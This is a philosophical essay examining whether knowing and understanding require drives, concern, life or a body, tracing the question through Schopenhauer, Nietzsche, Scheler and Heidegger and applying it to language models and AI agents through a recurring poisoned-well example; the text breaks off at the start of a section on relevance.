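# Whether knowledge and understanding require drives, a body or biological need

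## What does it mean to say that a machine has information but no knowledge?

Those who think that knowledge and understanding require drives, a body or biological need hold that a thing can store and use information while knowing nothing, because only beings that want, need, act or live can know. The view is older than computers. The nineteenth-century German philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer thought that the intellect serves the will. Some biologists and cognitive scientists hold versions of the view today, including enactivists, who see cognition as the activity by which a living being makes sense of its surroundings in light of its needs. People now also ask whether computer programs that answer questions in fluent prose know anything, and much of the disagreement about those programs comes from people using three words in different ways.

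### Information, knowledge, understanding

Information is what a signal or record indicates about the world, whether or not anyone uses it. Litmus turns red in acid and blue in alkali, so its colour carries information about the liquid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* analyses such cases as a coupling of two things, where the state of one goes reliably with the state of the other. Nobody needs to be able to read the signal. Scholars already regarded Egyptian hieroglyphs as information before the Rosetta Stone gave them a way in. (There are also mathematical theories that measure information in bits, which is a separate matter from what a message means.)

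Knowledge requires more than information. On the traditional analysis, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001), a person knows something if it is true, she believes it, and she has justification for believing it. The third condition rules out lucky guesses. If a man feels sure for no reason that a coin will land tails, and it does, he still did not know it would. But even a belief that meets all three conditions seems able to be right by luck. The Indian philosopher Dharmottara, writing around 770, imagined thirsty travellers who see a mirage, walk to the spot, and happen to find real water under a rock. They had good reason to believe there was water there, and they were right, but they did not know it. Philosophers have proposed many revisions to this analysis, but none is widely accepted. What else knowledge requires is disputed, but a rough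 definition for now is that to know something is to get it right in a way that is not luck and that the knower can use.

Understanding is grasping how things are related well enough to explain them, infer from them and handle new cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) points out that a person can know that it is raining by opening her eyes and have no idea why. *Machine understanding*, by Chen, Grimm and colleagues, illustrates the difference with two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. One looks up the answer in a table of past measurements and gets 83% of a test right. The other computes it from Newton's formula, ignores air resistance, and gets 76%. Only the second program can answer for a time that is not in the table, but the first would rank higher if understanding were equated with the test score.

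### The poisoned well

Take the sentence "the well is poisoned", and suppose that it is true.

A survey of a district's water might contain a sentence warning about a well. The sentence is a row of ink marks that any literate person can read as a warning, but the book cannot use it. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on information, Plato complained that a written text only repeats the same words when questioned. The page also stays the same if someone cleans the well, and the book is unaffected by whatever the water contains.

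A chemical sensor in the shaft stores very little, perhaps a voltage that rises with the concentration of the toxin and a threshold above which a siren sounds. But it responds to changes in the well, so the siren stops if someone cleans the water. This is use of information of a sort, and the same encyclopedia entry grants as much to an amoeba and a photocell, which exploit such correlations without processing any meaning. The sensor does no more than this, since nothing in it connects the toxin with the dead birds on the path. A driver who glances at the fuel gauge forms a belief about the petrol, and the gauge is only the vehicle of that belief, in the terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The sensor likewise looks like a vehicle for whoever hears the siren. A strong toxin might affect the sensor by corroding its electrodes, but most people would not go further and call this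 a loss for the sensor.

Now a thirsty villager hears the siren. She remembers it, walks on to the spring, keeps her children away, and works out that the goats that drank this morning will be sick by night. If the siren has given two false alarms this month, she may doubt it. She wants to drink the water, but what she has learned holds her back, and she may die if she gets it wrong. She is the only uncontroversial knower in the series. She is also alive, has drives, senses and limbs, and cares about what happens. Because she has all of these, we cannot tell from her case alone which of them, if any, makes her a knower.

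A language model is a neural network, a large web of simple calculating units with adjustable connections, that developers train to predict text. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes how this training usually works. The network first learns to predict the next word or part of a word in a body of writing that often contains trillions of words. Developers then train it on example conversations and on people's rankings of its replies, until it can follow instructions. Training leaves the network with a vast set of numbers, the strengths of its connections, but it can also use a sentence that a user types in. If a user tells the model that the village well is poisoned, it can list symptoms, draft a notice for the village, or explain what the poisoning means for the goats.

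Millière and Buckner call it a fallacy to say that a language model only predicts the next word, because the objective that shaped a system does not completely describe what the system does. They ask whether an internal state carries information about some feature and whether the system uses that information. Researchers have tested both for grammar. They could read from a model's internal activity whether the subject of a sentence was singular or plural, and when they erased that information, the model got worse at choosing the verb. So a language model, unlike a book, uses at least some of the information it carries.

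It is much less clear whether a machine believes anything, and on the traditional analysis there is no knowledge without belief. Doubters point out that a model's answers change with the wording of the question, which would not happen if it had settled beliefs. Millière and Buckner report the opposing view of the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, who argue that a system that answers questions must have the beliefs that answering presupposes. Knowledge may not even require belief. In 1966 Colin Radford described a quiz contestant who thinks he is guessing but gets most of his English history right. Radford concluded that the man knows the dates without believing them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics reply that he has beliefs he is unaware of, or else that he lacks justification and so does not know.

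Justification is a problem for the model too. *The Polite Liar* (2025), which attributes only "knowledge-like functional states" to language models, describes a model that gives a customer a parcel's arrival time without access to the tracking data. The statement may be true, but the model has no evidence for it. A model that answers whether a well is safe without a test result is in the same position. The model also doesn't drink the water, so a wrong answer could kill the person who asked without changing any of the model's parameters.

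The last case is an AI agent, an AI system that takes many steps with tools to reach a goal and is usually built on a language model. Suppose one runs the village's water supply. It reads the sensor, closes a valve, switches to the reserve tank, orders a laboratory test and texts the residents. Some products now on sale do less than this. Emerson (2026), which sells control systems to power and water plants, says its new agents watch the plant and recommend actions while human operators keep command. But the example is plausible. Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco’s Fadhili gas plant* describes AI agents, trained by trial and error in a simulator, that control one unit of a Saudi gas plant, with the plant's ordinary safety systems still in place. In early results, the unit used 10–15% less steam.

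The water agent holds the same sentence as the book and can do more about it than the villager can. It has a goal in that its behaviour is organised to bring about clean water in the pipes. It is less clear whether the outcome matters to the agent. If it fails, people fall ill, but the agent keeps running or an engineer replaces it. Patrick Butlin, another philosopher whom Millière and Buckner discuss, distinguishes pursuing goals from having desires. On his account, desires also require practical reasoning about one's goals and a coherent set of goals acquired through learning, whereas most present agents get their goals from their designers.

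### Four requirements

People who deny that the model or the agent knows about the well may have any of four claims in mind:

- The drive requirement: only a being with drives can know or understand. A drive is a standing push towards or away from something, such as hunger, that a creature does not first have to reason its way to.
- The concern requirement: only a being to which outcomes matter can know or understand.
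- The life requirement: only a living, self-maintaining being can know or understand.
- The body requirement: knowing or understanding needs senses or a body that acts in the world.

The four features normally occur together in a healthy animal, which makes it easy to argue for one and conclude another, but they can occur separately. A completely paralysed person still gets hungry and cares what happens to her family, so she has drives, concern and life without a body that acts. (She may still see and hear, which satisfies the looser form of the body requirement.) A robot with cameras and wheels has senses and a body that acts, but no metabolism. A patient in a deep coma is alive, and his body digests and heals, but hunger does not motivate him and, as far as anyone can tell, nothing matters to him at the time. Some enactivists would dispute the last point because they think every living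 thing has a stake in its own survival.

An example of concern without a body or biological needs has to be imaginary. The angels of traditional theology have neither, yet they care a great deal about how people behave. A robot vacuum cleaner has a tendency to act without any apparent concern. It returns to its dock whenever its charge runs low, but hardly anyone supposes that a flat battery matters to it. It is debatable whether this tendency counts as a drive.

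Biological need, meaning whatever a living thing must obtain or avoid to survive, is more closely tied to life than drives or a body are. It differs from drive, since people need vitamin D but never hunger for it.

The differences between the four claims matter because they exclude different machines. A language model mounted in a robot may meet the body requirement, but the life requirement would still exclude it. A defender of the drive requirement has to say whether a drive built in by an engineer would count.

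### Origin and nature

Even if every knower so far belongs to a lineage in which brains evolved to find food and escape predators, it does not follow that knowledge requires such a brain. The first claim is about how knowledge came to exist, and the second is about what knowledge consists in. Similarly, the earliest writing in Mesopotamia kept accounts of grain and livestock, but a love letter, which keeps no accounts, is also writing.

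The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that an account of what knowledge is has to hold in every possible case, so a single conceivable knower without a feature the account requires would refute it, even if no such knower has ever lived. Even a thorough survey of the animal kingdom therefore cannot establish any of the four requirements as part of what knowledge is.

The same gap between information and knowledge also appears within one person's life. Chen and colleagues consider the idea that nobody could adequately understand love without having felt it. Even if that is right, the feeling could cause the understanding without being part of it.

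Teleological theories offer one respectable way to argue from a thing's origin to its nature. On these theories, what a mental state represents depends on the selection process that gave the state its function, so its history is part of its nature. An argument that uses such a theory as an extra premise may still not show that knowledge requires biology, because Chen and colleagues count learning, as well as natural selection, among the processes that can confer a function. Language models have a history of training, even though they did not evolve as animals did.

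### The main rival

Functionalism is the view that a mental state is defined by what it does (its causes, its effects and its links to other states) rather than by what it is made of. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2008) compares this to a mousetrap, since anything that traps or kills mice counts as one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) uses the example of pain. Very roughly, pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to produce wincing, the belief that something is wrong with the body, and the desire to be rid of the state. In humans, some pattern of nerve activity plays this role. On the functionalist view, an android would be in pain if its circuits played the same role.

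By this definition, believing that the well is poisoned would mean being in whatever state sirens and dead birds tend to cause and that leads to avoiding the water, warning others and worrying about the goats. The villager has such a state in her brain, but the definition doesn't require a brain.

On a functionalist view, a machine that has information does not automatically have knowledge, because a belief produces behaviour only in combination with other states. The belief that it will rain leads someone who wants to stay dry to take an umbrella, but not someone who likes singing in the rain. Behaviourists, the psychologists who tried to explain behaviour without mentioning mental states, faced this problem in the laboratory. They typically kept their rats below normal body weight, and critics pointed out, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, that the experiments tacitly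 relied on the rats being hungry and wanting the food. So a functionalist may well agree that nothing can have beliefs unless something in it plays the role of wanting. But she denies that thirst or living tissue must play that role. She therefore rejects the claim that knowledge requires life. Whether she also rejects the claim that it requires drives depends on what the defenders of that claim mean by "drive".

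### The argument

The case against machine knowledge has many versions and one skeleton:

1. Knowing requires X.
2. AI systems lack X.
3. So AI systems do not know.

For X, put drives, concern, life, or a body. The reasoning is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise.

A critic can refute the first premise, that knowledge requires X, by showing one possible knower without X. Without such a case, the critic has to explain why X accompanies knowledge in animals while treating X only as a cause or origin of knowledge. A defender can respond by narrowing the claim, and sometimes should. Defays (2026), in *Forms of Understanding in Artificial Intelligence*, reports the philosopher David Chalmers's distinction between being able to explain a thing, being able to use it, and having the experience of understanding it. Defays adds an experiential kind that depends on a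 body, since understanding "slippery" is partly a matter of having nearly fallen. He thinks that present AI systems lack this kind, but also that understanding as a whole may not entirely require a body. A requirement could then hold for one sort of understanding and fail for another. For example, a villager who survived drinking bad water has an experiential understanding of it that a toxicologist does not need.

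The second premise is false if even one actual AI system has X. If X is a body, producing such a system is a task for roboticists. If X is life, the prospect looks remote. If X is drives or concern, the answer depends on what those words mean, and they have to mean the same thing in both premises. If knowing requires only a goal in the thin sense, the water agent has one and the second premise is false. If knowing requires that something be at stake for the knower, the agent may well not meet that requirement, but then the first premise needs an argument that a goal without a stake is not enough.

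## Why did Schopenhauer hold that knowledge serves the will?

Anyone who holds that only a being with drives can know owes an argument for it. Arthur Schopenhauer (1788–1860) worked out one of the fullest, in a book whose first volume he finished at Dresden in 1818. Schopenhauer (1909), in *The World As Will And Idea*, starts a long way from drives, with how a creature gets from having a sensation to seeing a thing. (The year is that of an English printing, and newer translators write "Representation" where this one has "Idea".)

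### Understanding and reason

A sensation is a change in the body, such as light falling on the retina or pressure on a fingertip. On Schopenhauer's account, a creature perceives an object, such as a tree or a stone, only when it passes from this change to its cause and places that cause in the space around it. He calls the power to do this the understanding, and says its only function is to pass from effect to cause and back. It does this immediately and without words, so his term is narrower than the everyday one, which includes being able to explain things.

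Schopenhauer used illusions as part of his evidence. The moon looks larger near the horizon than overhead, although instruments show that its image in the eye is no larger. Schopenhauer thought that we take the moon's fainter light near the horizon as a sign of distance and so see a bigger moon. The moon still looks larger to someone who knows that thick air dims its light. He concluded that perceiving involves an inference that abstract thought cannot correct.

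If perceiving an object takes understanding, every animal has some, since every animal perceives objects. A puppy on a table wants to jump down but doesn't dare, because it foresees the effect of its weight. An elephant that had crossed many bridges on its way through Europe refused to cross one that it thought too weak, though it had seen men and horses go over. Scientific discovery differs from these cases only in degree. Robert Hooke, whom Schopenhauer credits with discovering the law of gravitation, also went immediately from an effect to its cause.

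Reason, by contrast, belongs to humans alone. It forms concepts, which are general ideas attached to words, and so lets people plan, keep records and tell each other things. Schopenhauer illustrates its absence with orang-utans, which warm themselves at a fire they have found but never add wood to it. Knowing in the strict sense (*wissen*) means having at one's command true judgments that rest on some ground outside themselves. By that definition a dog knows nothing, although it perceives, remembers and dreams. But when Schopenhauer writes that knowledge serves the will, he means cognition in general, expressly including what comes through the senses.

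Schopenhauer held that reason changes the form of what we know but never adds to it. A good billiard player grasps by eye how the balls will rebound. A student of mechanics has the same knowledge in formulas, which she can write down, teach, and use to plan a machine that takes many people months to build. But the formulas get their content from perception, and concepts that never led back to perception would be empty. Schopenhauer also thought that speech and the grasp of causes could exist without each other. He used to visit an eleven-year-old boy in an asylum who had reason, since he spoke and followed what others said. But at every visit the boy marvelled at the reflections in Schopenhauer's eyeglass because he never grasped how they came about, and Schopenhauer rated his understanding below that of many animals.

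### The body from the inside

Schopenhauer introduces wanting in the second book of the volume, where he asks what the world is besides something that people perceive. A pure knower, "a winged cherub without a body", who watched a human arm would notice that it reaches out whenever bread appears, as regularly as a stone falls when released, but he would understand the reaching no better than the falling. We have more insight, at least into our own arms, because we know them both as objects we can look at and as what we move.

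Schopenhauer claims that the act of will and the movement of the arm are one event, not cause and effect. A person knows this event in two ways, from the inside and by perception. If she decides to get up at six, her decision is only a plan until she gets up, and then it becomes an act of will. Pain and pleasure also belong to what she knows from the inside. They do not depict anything. Pain consists in an impression going against the will, and pleasure in an impression going with it.

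Schopenhauer extends his claim from single movements to the whole body, which he takes to be will in visible form. On his view, teeth, throat and bowels are hunger seen from outside. He then applies the claim to everything else. Each of us knows only one object from the inside, our own body, so we must suppose either that it is unlike all others and the rest of the world is mere appearance, or that other things have an inner side of the same kind. He thought that sincere believers in the first alternative could be found only in a madhouse. He concludes that the force that pulls a stone down, turns a magnet north or builds a crystal is also will. By "will" in this wide sense he means blind striving, and he calls the idea that a stone has a purpose in mind insane. He names the whole family after human willing because we know that member best. The argument rests on an analogy from a single case.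 The analogy has some support when applied to other people, who resemble us in behaviour and anatomy, but not when applied to a magnet.

### Causes, stimuli and motives

If striving is everywhere, knowledge needs a special explanation, because most of nature strives without it. Schopenhauer distinguishes three kinds of cause. A cause in the narrow sense undergoes as much change as it produces, as when one billiard ball strikes another, and its effect grows in proportion to its strength. A stimulus lacks that proportion, so a slight increase in it may greatly increase the effect or cancel it. Plants respond to stimuli, and so do our digestion and our pupils. A motive is a cause that acts by being known.

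Murphy (2022), in *‘Fine, Invisible Threads’*, a peer-reviewed study of Schopenhauer's theory of motivation, illustrates motives with an owl that sees a vole and dives at once. The sight of the vole is the owl's motive. A man who passes a bakery thinks that some bread would be nice, then goes in and queues instead of lunging for the loaves. Schopenhauer compared what an animal sees to a coarse rope that pulls it along, and the thoughts that steer people to "fine, invisible threads".

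With these distinctions in place, he can say what an intellect is for. His argument, in section 27 of the first volume, goes roughly like this:

1. A plant lives on what reaches it, so it only has to respond to stimuli.
2. An animal's food is more particular, and so many other creatures are in the way that an animal which waited for food to arrive would have a poor chance.
3. So the animal has to look for its food and select it, which means moving on account of things that are not yet touching it.
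4. Such things can move the animal only if it perceives them.
5. So the animal needs an intellect, and the brain is the organ of that intellect.

Schopenhauer calls knowledge "a means of supporting the individual and the species", like claws or a stomach. Human beings have more needs than other animals and face more dangers, so they also require reason, but it makes their actions less reliable. A magnet never turns the wrong way, but an animal can be deceived by an illusion, and a person can act on an imaginary motive. Schopenhauer's example is Agamemnon, who killed his daughter out of superstition.

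Schopenhauer cites instinct as evidence that, even in animals, striving doesn't need the intellect. A year-old bird builds a nest with no idea of the eggs that will lie in it. A stag beetle larva bores a hole in wood where it will change into an adult. If it will become a male, it makes the hole twice as big as a female would, leaving room for horns it can know nothing about.

If the argument works, it shows that a creature that lives by searching needs to know things, but not that only such a creature can know things. To reach that second conclusion, Schopenhauer would have to add that nothing else could bring an intellect into existence or give it anything to do, and the five steps contain no reason to believe that.

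### The servant in everyday life

More than two decades later, Schopenhauer published a second volume of supplements, with a chapter called "On The Primacy Of The Will In Self-Consciousness". The chapter draws most of its arguments from watching people and relies much less on stones and magnets than his earlier work did.

One of Schopenhauer's arguments is that a newborn baby understands almost nothing, yet it screams and wants with its whole strength. An insect also wants things as completely as a human being does. Intellect varies in degree from insects to scientists, but wanting is fully present from the start. Schopenhauer inferred that wanting is fundamental and intellect develops later.

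He also used tiredness as an argument. Thinking tires people and they have to sleep, he said, but nobody needs a rest from wanting. In deep sleep the intellect stops altogether, while the heart and digestion, which he counted as will, carry on.

Feelings also interfere with judgment. Fear and anger make people stupid, and hope makes them credulous. Schopenhauer observed that people who make mistakes in their accounts do so more often in their own favour, without intending to cheat. He also noticed that a person may have a wish for years and find out about it only when it comes true. An heir who feels a moment of joy at a relative's death learns, to his shame, what he had been hoping for. In such a case the intellect serves a will whose aims it has to discover from outside.

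His best-known image, which Murphy quotes from this volume, presents the will as a strong blind man carrying the intellect, a lame man who can see, on his shoulders. Scholars disagree about how much the intellect influences action. On Julian Young's reading, as Murphy reports it, reason only works out how to get what the will already wants, much as David Hume believed. Murphy thinks Schopenhauer allows some thoughts to move a person without any prior desire, for example when she vividly imagines a situation or recognises something. If Murphy is right, the intellect sometimes directs the will. But this dispute is about what makes people act, and settling it would not settle whether a mind that never acted could know anything.

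Schopenhauer's observations seem sound as psychology, but it's less clear that they support the claim that knowledge requires drives. The book-keeper's mistake is a mistake because the column has a correct total, whatever she would like it to be. When her wishes affect her addition, she knows less about her money than she otherwise would. So Schopenhauer shows that drives strongly influence the intellect, but mainly through cases in which they impair it.

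In another chapter of the same volume, Schopenhauer examines the intellect from outside, as a physiologist would. He describes it as a function of the brain, just as digestion is a function of the stomach. The rest of the body feeds the brain, and the brain in return manages the body's dealings with its surroundings. He concludes that an organ with this job is suited to tracking food, enemies and mates, and that we shouldn't expect it to reach the inner nature of things.

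Schopenhauer's account of hungry animals that come to need brains is hard to reconcile with his idealism. In the first volume he argues that space, time and matter exist only for a knower, so the whole world depended on the first eye that opened, even if it was an insect's. But the brain is a material thing, and a long history preceded that first eye. Schopenhauer saw the difficulty and held both that the first knower depends on a long chain of earlier causes and that this chain exists only for a knower. On his own view, then, his account of why animals need brains belongs to the world as it appears. A reader who doesn't share his idealism can still accept the biological account.

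### Does a computer lack will?

Schopenhauer's claim that knowledge serves the will does not give him a quick argument against machine knowledge. That argument would need the premise that computers have no will, which is false on his own theory. If the will is in stones and magnets, as he held, it is also in silicon and in the current that runs through it, and a computer has as much of it as any other lump of matter.

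He could say instead that a computer lacks the kind of will that makes a single living body. Schopenhauer denied that an organism is a collection of physical and chemical processes. A vital force uses those processes, he wrote, but they no more add up to it than a hammer and anvil add up to a blacksmith. A computer is presumably all hammer and anvil. This is a life requirement, though, and no longer a claim about will as such, and it relies on a vital force that biologists have long since given up. (Hans Jonas, in the twentieth century, defended a connection between life and mind that does without one.)

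The three kinds of cause do not settle whether a machine has cognition either. The chemical sensor in the poisoned well sounds a siren when the toxin passes a threshold. A trace more toxin can turn silence into a deafening noise, and this lack of proportion defines a stimulus, although Schopenhauer reserves stimuli for living things. The AI agent that runs the village's water supply closes a valve because the sensor reading is high. It acts on a motive if it cognises the reading and on something less if it doesn't, so we would have to know whether it has cognition before we could call the reading a motive. Whether its goals amount to a will in the ordinary sense is a separate question.

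When Schopenhauer says that knowledge serves the will, he is mostly describing how knowledge came to exist. He writes that it comes "originally" from the will and was "originally destined" for its service. He also says that knowledge belongs to the inner being of the higher forms of will, which sounds like a claim about what knowledge is, but he supports this only with the story about food.

Schopenhauer does make one claim about the nature of knowledge, which is that perception requires a sensitive body. He argues that the understanding has nothing to work on until the body changes and the creature feels the change. Most impressions on the body please or hurt, and so affect the will directly. The exceptions are the normal impressions of sight, hearing and touch, which are so faint that they do not affect the will, and these give us a world of objects. Light that is too strong hurts, and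 is then no longer mere material for seeing. So even when we just look at a tree, he thinks knowledge begins with impressions that do not stir the will.

### Knowing without willing

Schopenhauer goes much further in the third book of the first volume, which is about art. He says most people notice things only so far as they bear on what they want. They look at an object just long enough to find the concept it falls under, as a lazy man looks for a chair, and then lose interest. But someone can become so absorbed in a landscape that she forgets her plans and worries, and even herself as a particular person. Schopenhauer calls her a "pure knowing subject". In a stream, for example, she sees what it is for water to flow, rather than the accidental eddies and flecks of foam at this spot. He calls such permanent forms Ideas, after Plato.

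Schopenhauer regards this as better knowledge than the ordinary kind. He thinks science never comes to an end, because it only connects one appearance with another, while art reaches its goal whenever it grasps a single thing completely. He calls the capacity to stay in this state genius, and compares the genius's knowledge to the sun that reveals the world and an ordinary man's to a lamp that lights his path.

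Schopenhauer says that knowledge improves as the drives weaken and stop. If drives were part of what knowledge is, it would instead diminish as they weakened and vanish when they stopped. His view is therefore very poor support for the claim that knowledge requires drives.

A defender can reply that the drives are still there. The absorbed spectator has a body that she must feed, and her intellect remains an organ of that body. Schopenhauer explains genius in these terms, as more intellect than an individual's will can use. He adds that this absorbed state takes great effort and cannot last, and that the rest of the time men of genius are much like other people. So the knower he describes still has a will, though it is quiet for a while.

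Every knower Schopenhauer describes has a will that keeps it alive and supplies its spare intellectual capacity. That doesn't make willing part of what knowledge is, just as a swimmer's need to breathe doesn't make breathing part of what swimming is. It would support the claim that knowledge requires drives if there were also a reason why the spare capacity could have no other source. Schopenhauer never considers whether it could, for example if an engineer built an intellect and ran it on mains electricity.

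The bodiless cherub suggests a better reply. For Schopenhauer, the Ideas that an artist contemplates are stages in which the will shows itself, and we recognise them as such because we know will from the inside. A cherub at a performance of *King Lear* could learn when people weep and what they do next, but it would not understand their suffering. On this view, a mind that had never wanted anything would lack an understanding of wanting, suffering and similar states, however much it had read. Nothing in the example suggests that the cherub would also misunderstand arsenic or how groundwater moves.

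### Nietzsche and Scheler make the claim stronger

Friedrich Nietzsche, who revered Schopenhauer as a young man, came to think that the pure knowing subject was a fiction. In *On the Genealogy of Morality* (1887, third essay, section 12), he warns philosophers against this idea of a knower without will, pain or place in time. He compares it to an eye that looks in no particular direction, which cannot exist. He argues that we always see from a perspective, and that our feelings give us perspectives. He redefines objectivity as the ability to control one's feelings for and against a thing and to use the differences between them. In his view, the more feelings we bring to a thing, the more complete our concept of it will be, and removing the will altogether, if we could, would cripple the intellect.

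The example of a poisoned well shows what Schopenhauer means. A thirsty villager notices how far it is to the spring, the well's owner notices who had a reason to harm him, and a mother thinks of what her children drank this morning. Each sees something because of what they want or fear, and someone who could take up all their points of view would know more about the situation than someone indifferent to it.

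Nietzsche goes further in an earlier passage, section 333 of *The Gay Science* (1882). Spinoza had written that he tried not to laugh at human actions, or lament or detest them, but to understand them. Nietzsche answers that understanding is made out of the impulses to laugh, lament and detest. On his account, each impulse first presents its one-sided view of the thing, then they fight, and sometimes they reach a settlement in which each gets its due. Because we are conscious only of the settlement, we imagine that understanding is calm and opposed to the drives, when it is actually a way the drives behave towards one another.

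Schopenhauer held that the intellect is a tool that the will made and that, in a few people, can work independently of the will. Nietzsche did not separate the intellect from the drives, so in his view nothing would be left to do the knowing if the drives were gone. His is clearly a claim about what knowing is.

His arguments don't quite establish that conclusion. A perspective requires a position, but a position need not be a want, since a camera has one too. He may answer that a camera picks nothing out as important. That seems right, but it makes this an argument about relevance. He also needs to explain what makes a settlement among drives correct. The villager, the owner and the mother could all agree that the well is safe and still die from drinking its water. Drives may well explain what people notice and which questions they ask, but they don't explain why one answer is true and another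 false, and knowing something requires at least getting it right.

The German philosopher Max Scheler (1874–1928) gave the drives a more precise role. In works of the 1920s, among them *Idealism and Realism* and *The Human Place in the Cosmos*, he asked how we become aware that anything is real. He held that we learn this through resistance, when we strive towards something and meet an obstacle. Perceiving more of a thing's qualities can't tell us that it exists, because a perfect illusion of a wall would have the same colour, texture and shape as the wall. Perception and thought show us only what a thing is. The experience of resistance is more basic than a feeling of pressure in the hands, because the striving itself meets the obstacle. A being without drives could therefore have the whole content of the world before it, in every detail, and have no sense that any of it was real.

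Scheler doesn't conclude that all knowledge depends on drives. Like Schopenhauer, he thinks that people can hold back their drives and then consider what a thing essentially is without caring whether it exists. He attributes this capacity to what he calls spirit, which has no energy of its own and must borrow it from the drives. So on his theory, a being without drives might still know essences, even though it would lack contact with reality.

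Scheler's requirement is narrower than Nietzsche's, and I think it is harder to dismiss, because it answers a question functionalists also face, which is how having a description of a world differs from taking oneself to be in it. Still, people take the stars to be real, though the stars don't resist anyone's striving. Scheler would have to say that we first learn what reality is from things that get in our way and then extend the idea to the sky. Striving also isn't obviously the only thing that can meet with resistance, since a forecast can fail too. If a program predicts a dry day and its rain gauge fills up, the world hasn't matched its model, whether or not the program wanted a dry day. A follower of Scheler will say that a failed forecast is just one more piece of content unless it frustrates somebody. That may be true, but it needs a separate argument, which the experience of pushing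 against a wall doesn't provide.

### Calculating machines and AI

In his late collection *Parerga and Paralipomena*, Schopenhauer wrote that arithmetic is the lowest of all mental activities, as shown by its being the only one that a machine can also carry out. He added that such calculating machines were already in frequent use in England. The University of Warwick philosopher Bather Woods quotes the remark in *Schopenhauer's Inverted Turing Test*, an essay on his own site. He guesses that Schopenhauer was thinking of the inventions of Charles Babbage, the English mathematician who designed early mechanical computers.

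Bather Woods points out that Schopenhauer aimed the remark at mathematics and the reputation of mathematicians, and that we can learn little from it about what he thought of the machines. He calls the principle behind it an inverted Turing test. Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that if an interrogator cannot reliably tell a machine from a person, we have grounds to say that the machine can think. Schopenhauer instead concludes that if a machine can do something people do with their minds, then it was never a high form of intelligence.

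Schopenhauer's theory of number gives some reason for the choice of arithmetic. He held that we can perceive numbers only up to about ten, and that above that we have only abstract concepts, which for numbers are perfectly exact. Arithmetic is therefore the kind of reasoning furthest from perception. If all new knowledge comes from perception, one would expect machines to take over arithmetic before other kinds of thinking.

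The inverted version is a weak test, though, because nothing a machine did could count against it. In 1851 only one mental activity had been mechanised. Language models now draft letters and explain poisoning to villagers, but by Schopenhauer's principle this only lowers the standing of those activities. Bather Woods acknowledges that the humanist is sure people have something higher and sets out to find it without knowing what it is. That could be a fruitful way to study human intelligence, but it can't be evidence that machines lack knowledge, because it assumes they are inferior.

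Bather Woods thinks that Schopenhauer would have been horrified by AI for a different reason, his contempt for second-hand learning. Schopenhauer wrote that a truth we have merely learned sticks to us like a false tooth or a wax nose, and that only what we have thought out for ourselves really belongs to us. One could apply this to language models, which get nearly everything from other people's writing. The best version of the argument is that knowing something requires having put the belief together oneself, so that it has a place among one's other beliefs and one can say why one holds it. That is a serious condition, and many human beliefs would fail it too, including most of what anyone knows about history. But it concerns how the knower arrived at a belief and doesn't require the knower to have drives.

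The most direct application is a post on a personal blog, which lacks the standing of the scholarly work. In *On the Understanding*, aleksandar-b argues that two common objections to the idea of a generally intelligent machine, that it could not truly understand and that it could not create new knowledge, are closely related. The post starts from Schopenhauer's division of labour. New knowledge of causes enters only when somebody perceives an effect and finds its cause, as scientists do, or works from known causes towards a result, as engineers do. Reason stores and recombines what they find. The blogger says that present AI systems are excellent at storing and recombining, and that they apply existing knowledge to new situations, which can look like discovery without being it.

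The blogger's example is the coffee test, which Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed. A machine passes if it can walk into a stranger's house and make a cup of coffee. People learn to make coffee by pressing a button and seeing what comes out. In a strange kitchen, the coffee maker may take pods, the filter may be missing, or the buttons may have no labels. For Schopenhauer, a cause is a whole set of conditions, never a single object, so the old instructions may fail if one condition has changed. Then one has to tinker until the coffee maker works, and skill with instructions can't replace that.

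This is fair to Schopenhauer on the main point, since he did hold that reason only gives a new form to what perception has supplied. The boy in the asylum, who could talk but couldn't see how a reflection came about, would have illustrated this well. But the inference from what reason cannot do to what AI cannot do is doubtful. The agents that control part of the Saudi gas plant learned by tinkering, through trial and error, though in a simulator whose laws engineers had written. Researchers can investigate whether a system could also learn causes from records alone, and Schopenhauer's distinction doesn't settle that question. The blogger allows that robotics and continual learning may one day bring machines closer to understanding in Schopenhauer's sense.

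The blogger's argument comes from Schopenhauer but, oddly, leaves out the will. The blogger thinks machines lack perception and experiment, but a robot that learned by trial and error to make a decent cup of coffee would have both without wanting any coffee.

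## Must anything matter to a knower?

A robot might make decent coffee without any drive towards coffee. It might also not care whether the guest likes the coffee or the kitchen burns down. If the concern requirement is right, that lack of concern alone would keep the robot from knowing anything. Concern is broader than drives. A mathematician may care whether a proof is correct, and a dying man may care what becomes of his garden, though neither feels anything much like hunger. Schopenhauer and Nietzsche wrote mostly about drives. The broader requirement came into the debate about AI from Martin Heidegger, the German philosopher who published *Being and Time* in 1927.

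### Heidegger and the empty jar

Heidegger thought that in everyday life we see what things are for before we see them as plain objects with a size and a colour. David Weinberger, a researcher at Harvard, applied this idea to chatbots in a 2026 essay for the MIT Press Reader. The Vietnamese news outlet Kiến Thức reports his example of an empty jar, which can be a cup or a plant pot depending on the circumstances. Someone thirsty sees something to drink from, while someone holding a seedling sees somewhere to plant it.

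On Heidegger's account, the jar is a cup only because it belongs with other things, such as a tap, water and a table, each of which is also for something. If we keep asking what a thing is for, we eventually come to a way of living that somebody is trying to maintain, such as being a good host. Only a being whose own life is at issue for it can supply such an end. Heidegger calls this concern with one's own life care (*Sorge*), which is different from kindness because a thoroughly selfish person has it too.

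He allowed that we can also look at the jar in a detached way and measure its volume. We tend to do this when something goes wrong, such as a leak. But he held that detached knowledge depends on practical involvement, meaning that measuring is itself one way a being with concerns deals with the world. This is a stronger claim than that knowledge originates in practice, with people handling jars before they learn to measure them.

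Weinberger adds, in Kiến Thức's summary, that hunger makes us look for food, pain makes us avoid danger, and tiredness makes us rest. We also care about particular people and animals, such as a certain relative or pet. A chatbot can describe hunger without experiencing it. But Weinberger concludes that chatbots lack consciousness. To conclude that they lack knowledge or understanding, one needs a reason why knowing should depend on caring about things. Hubert Dreyfus had offered such a reason half a century earlier.

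### How do people tell what is relevant?

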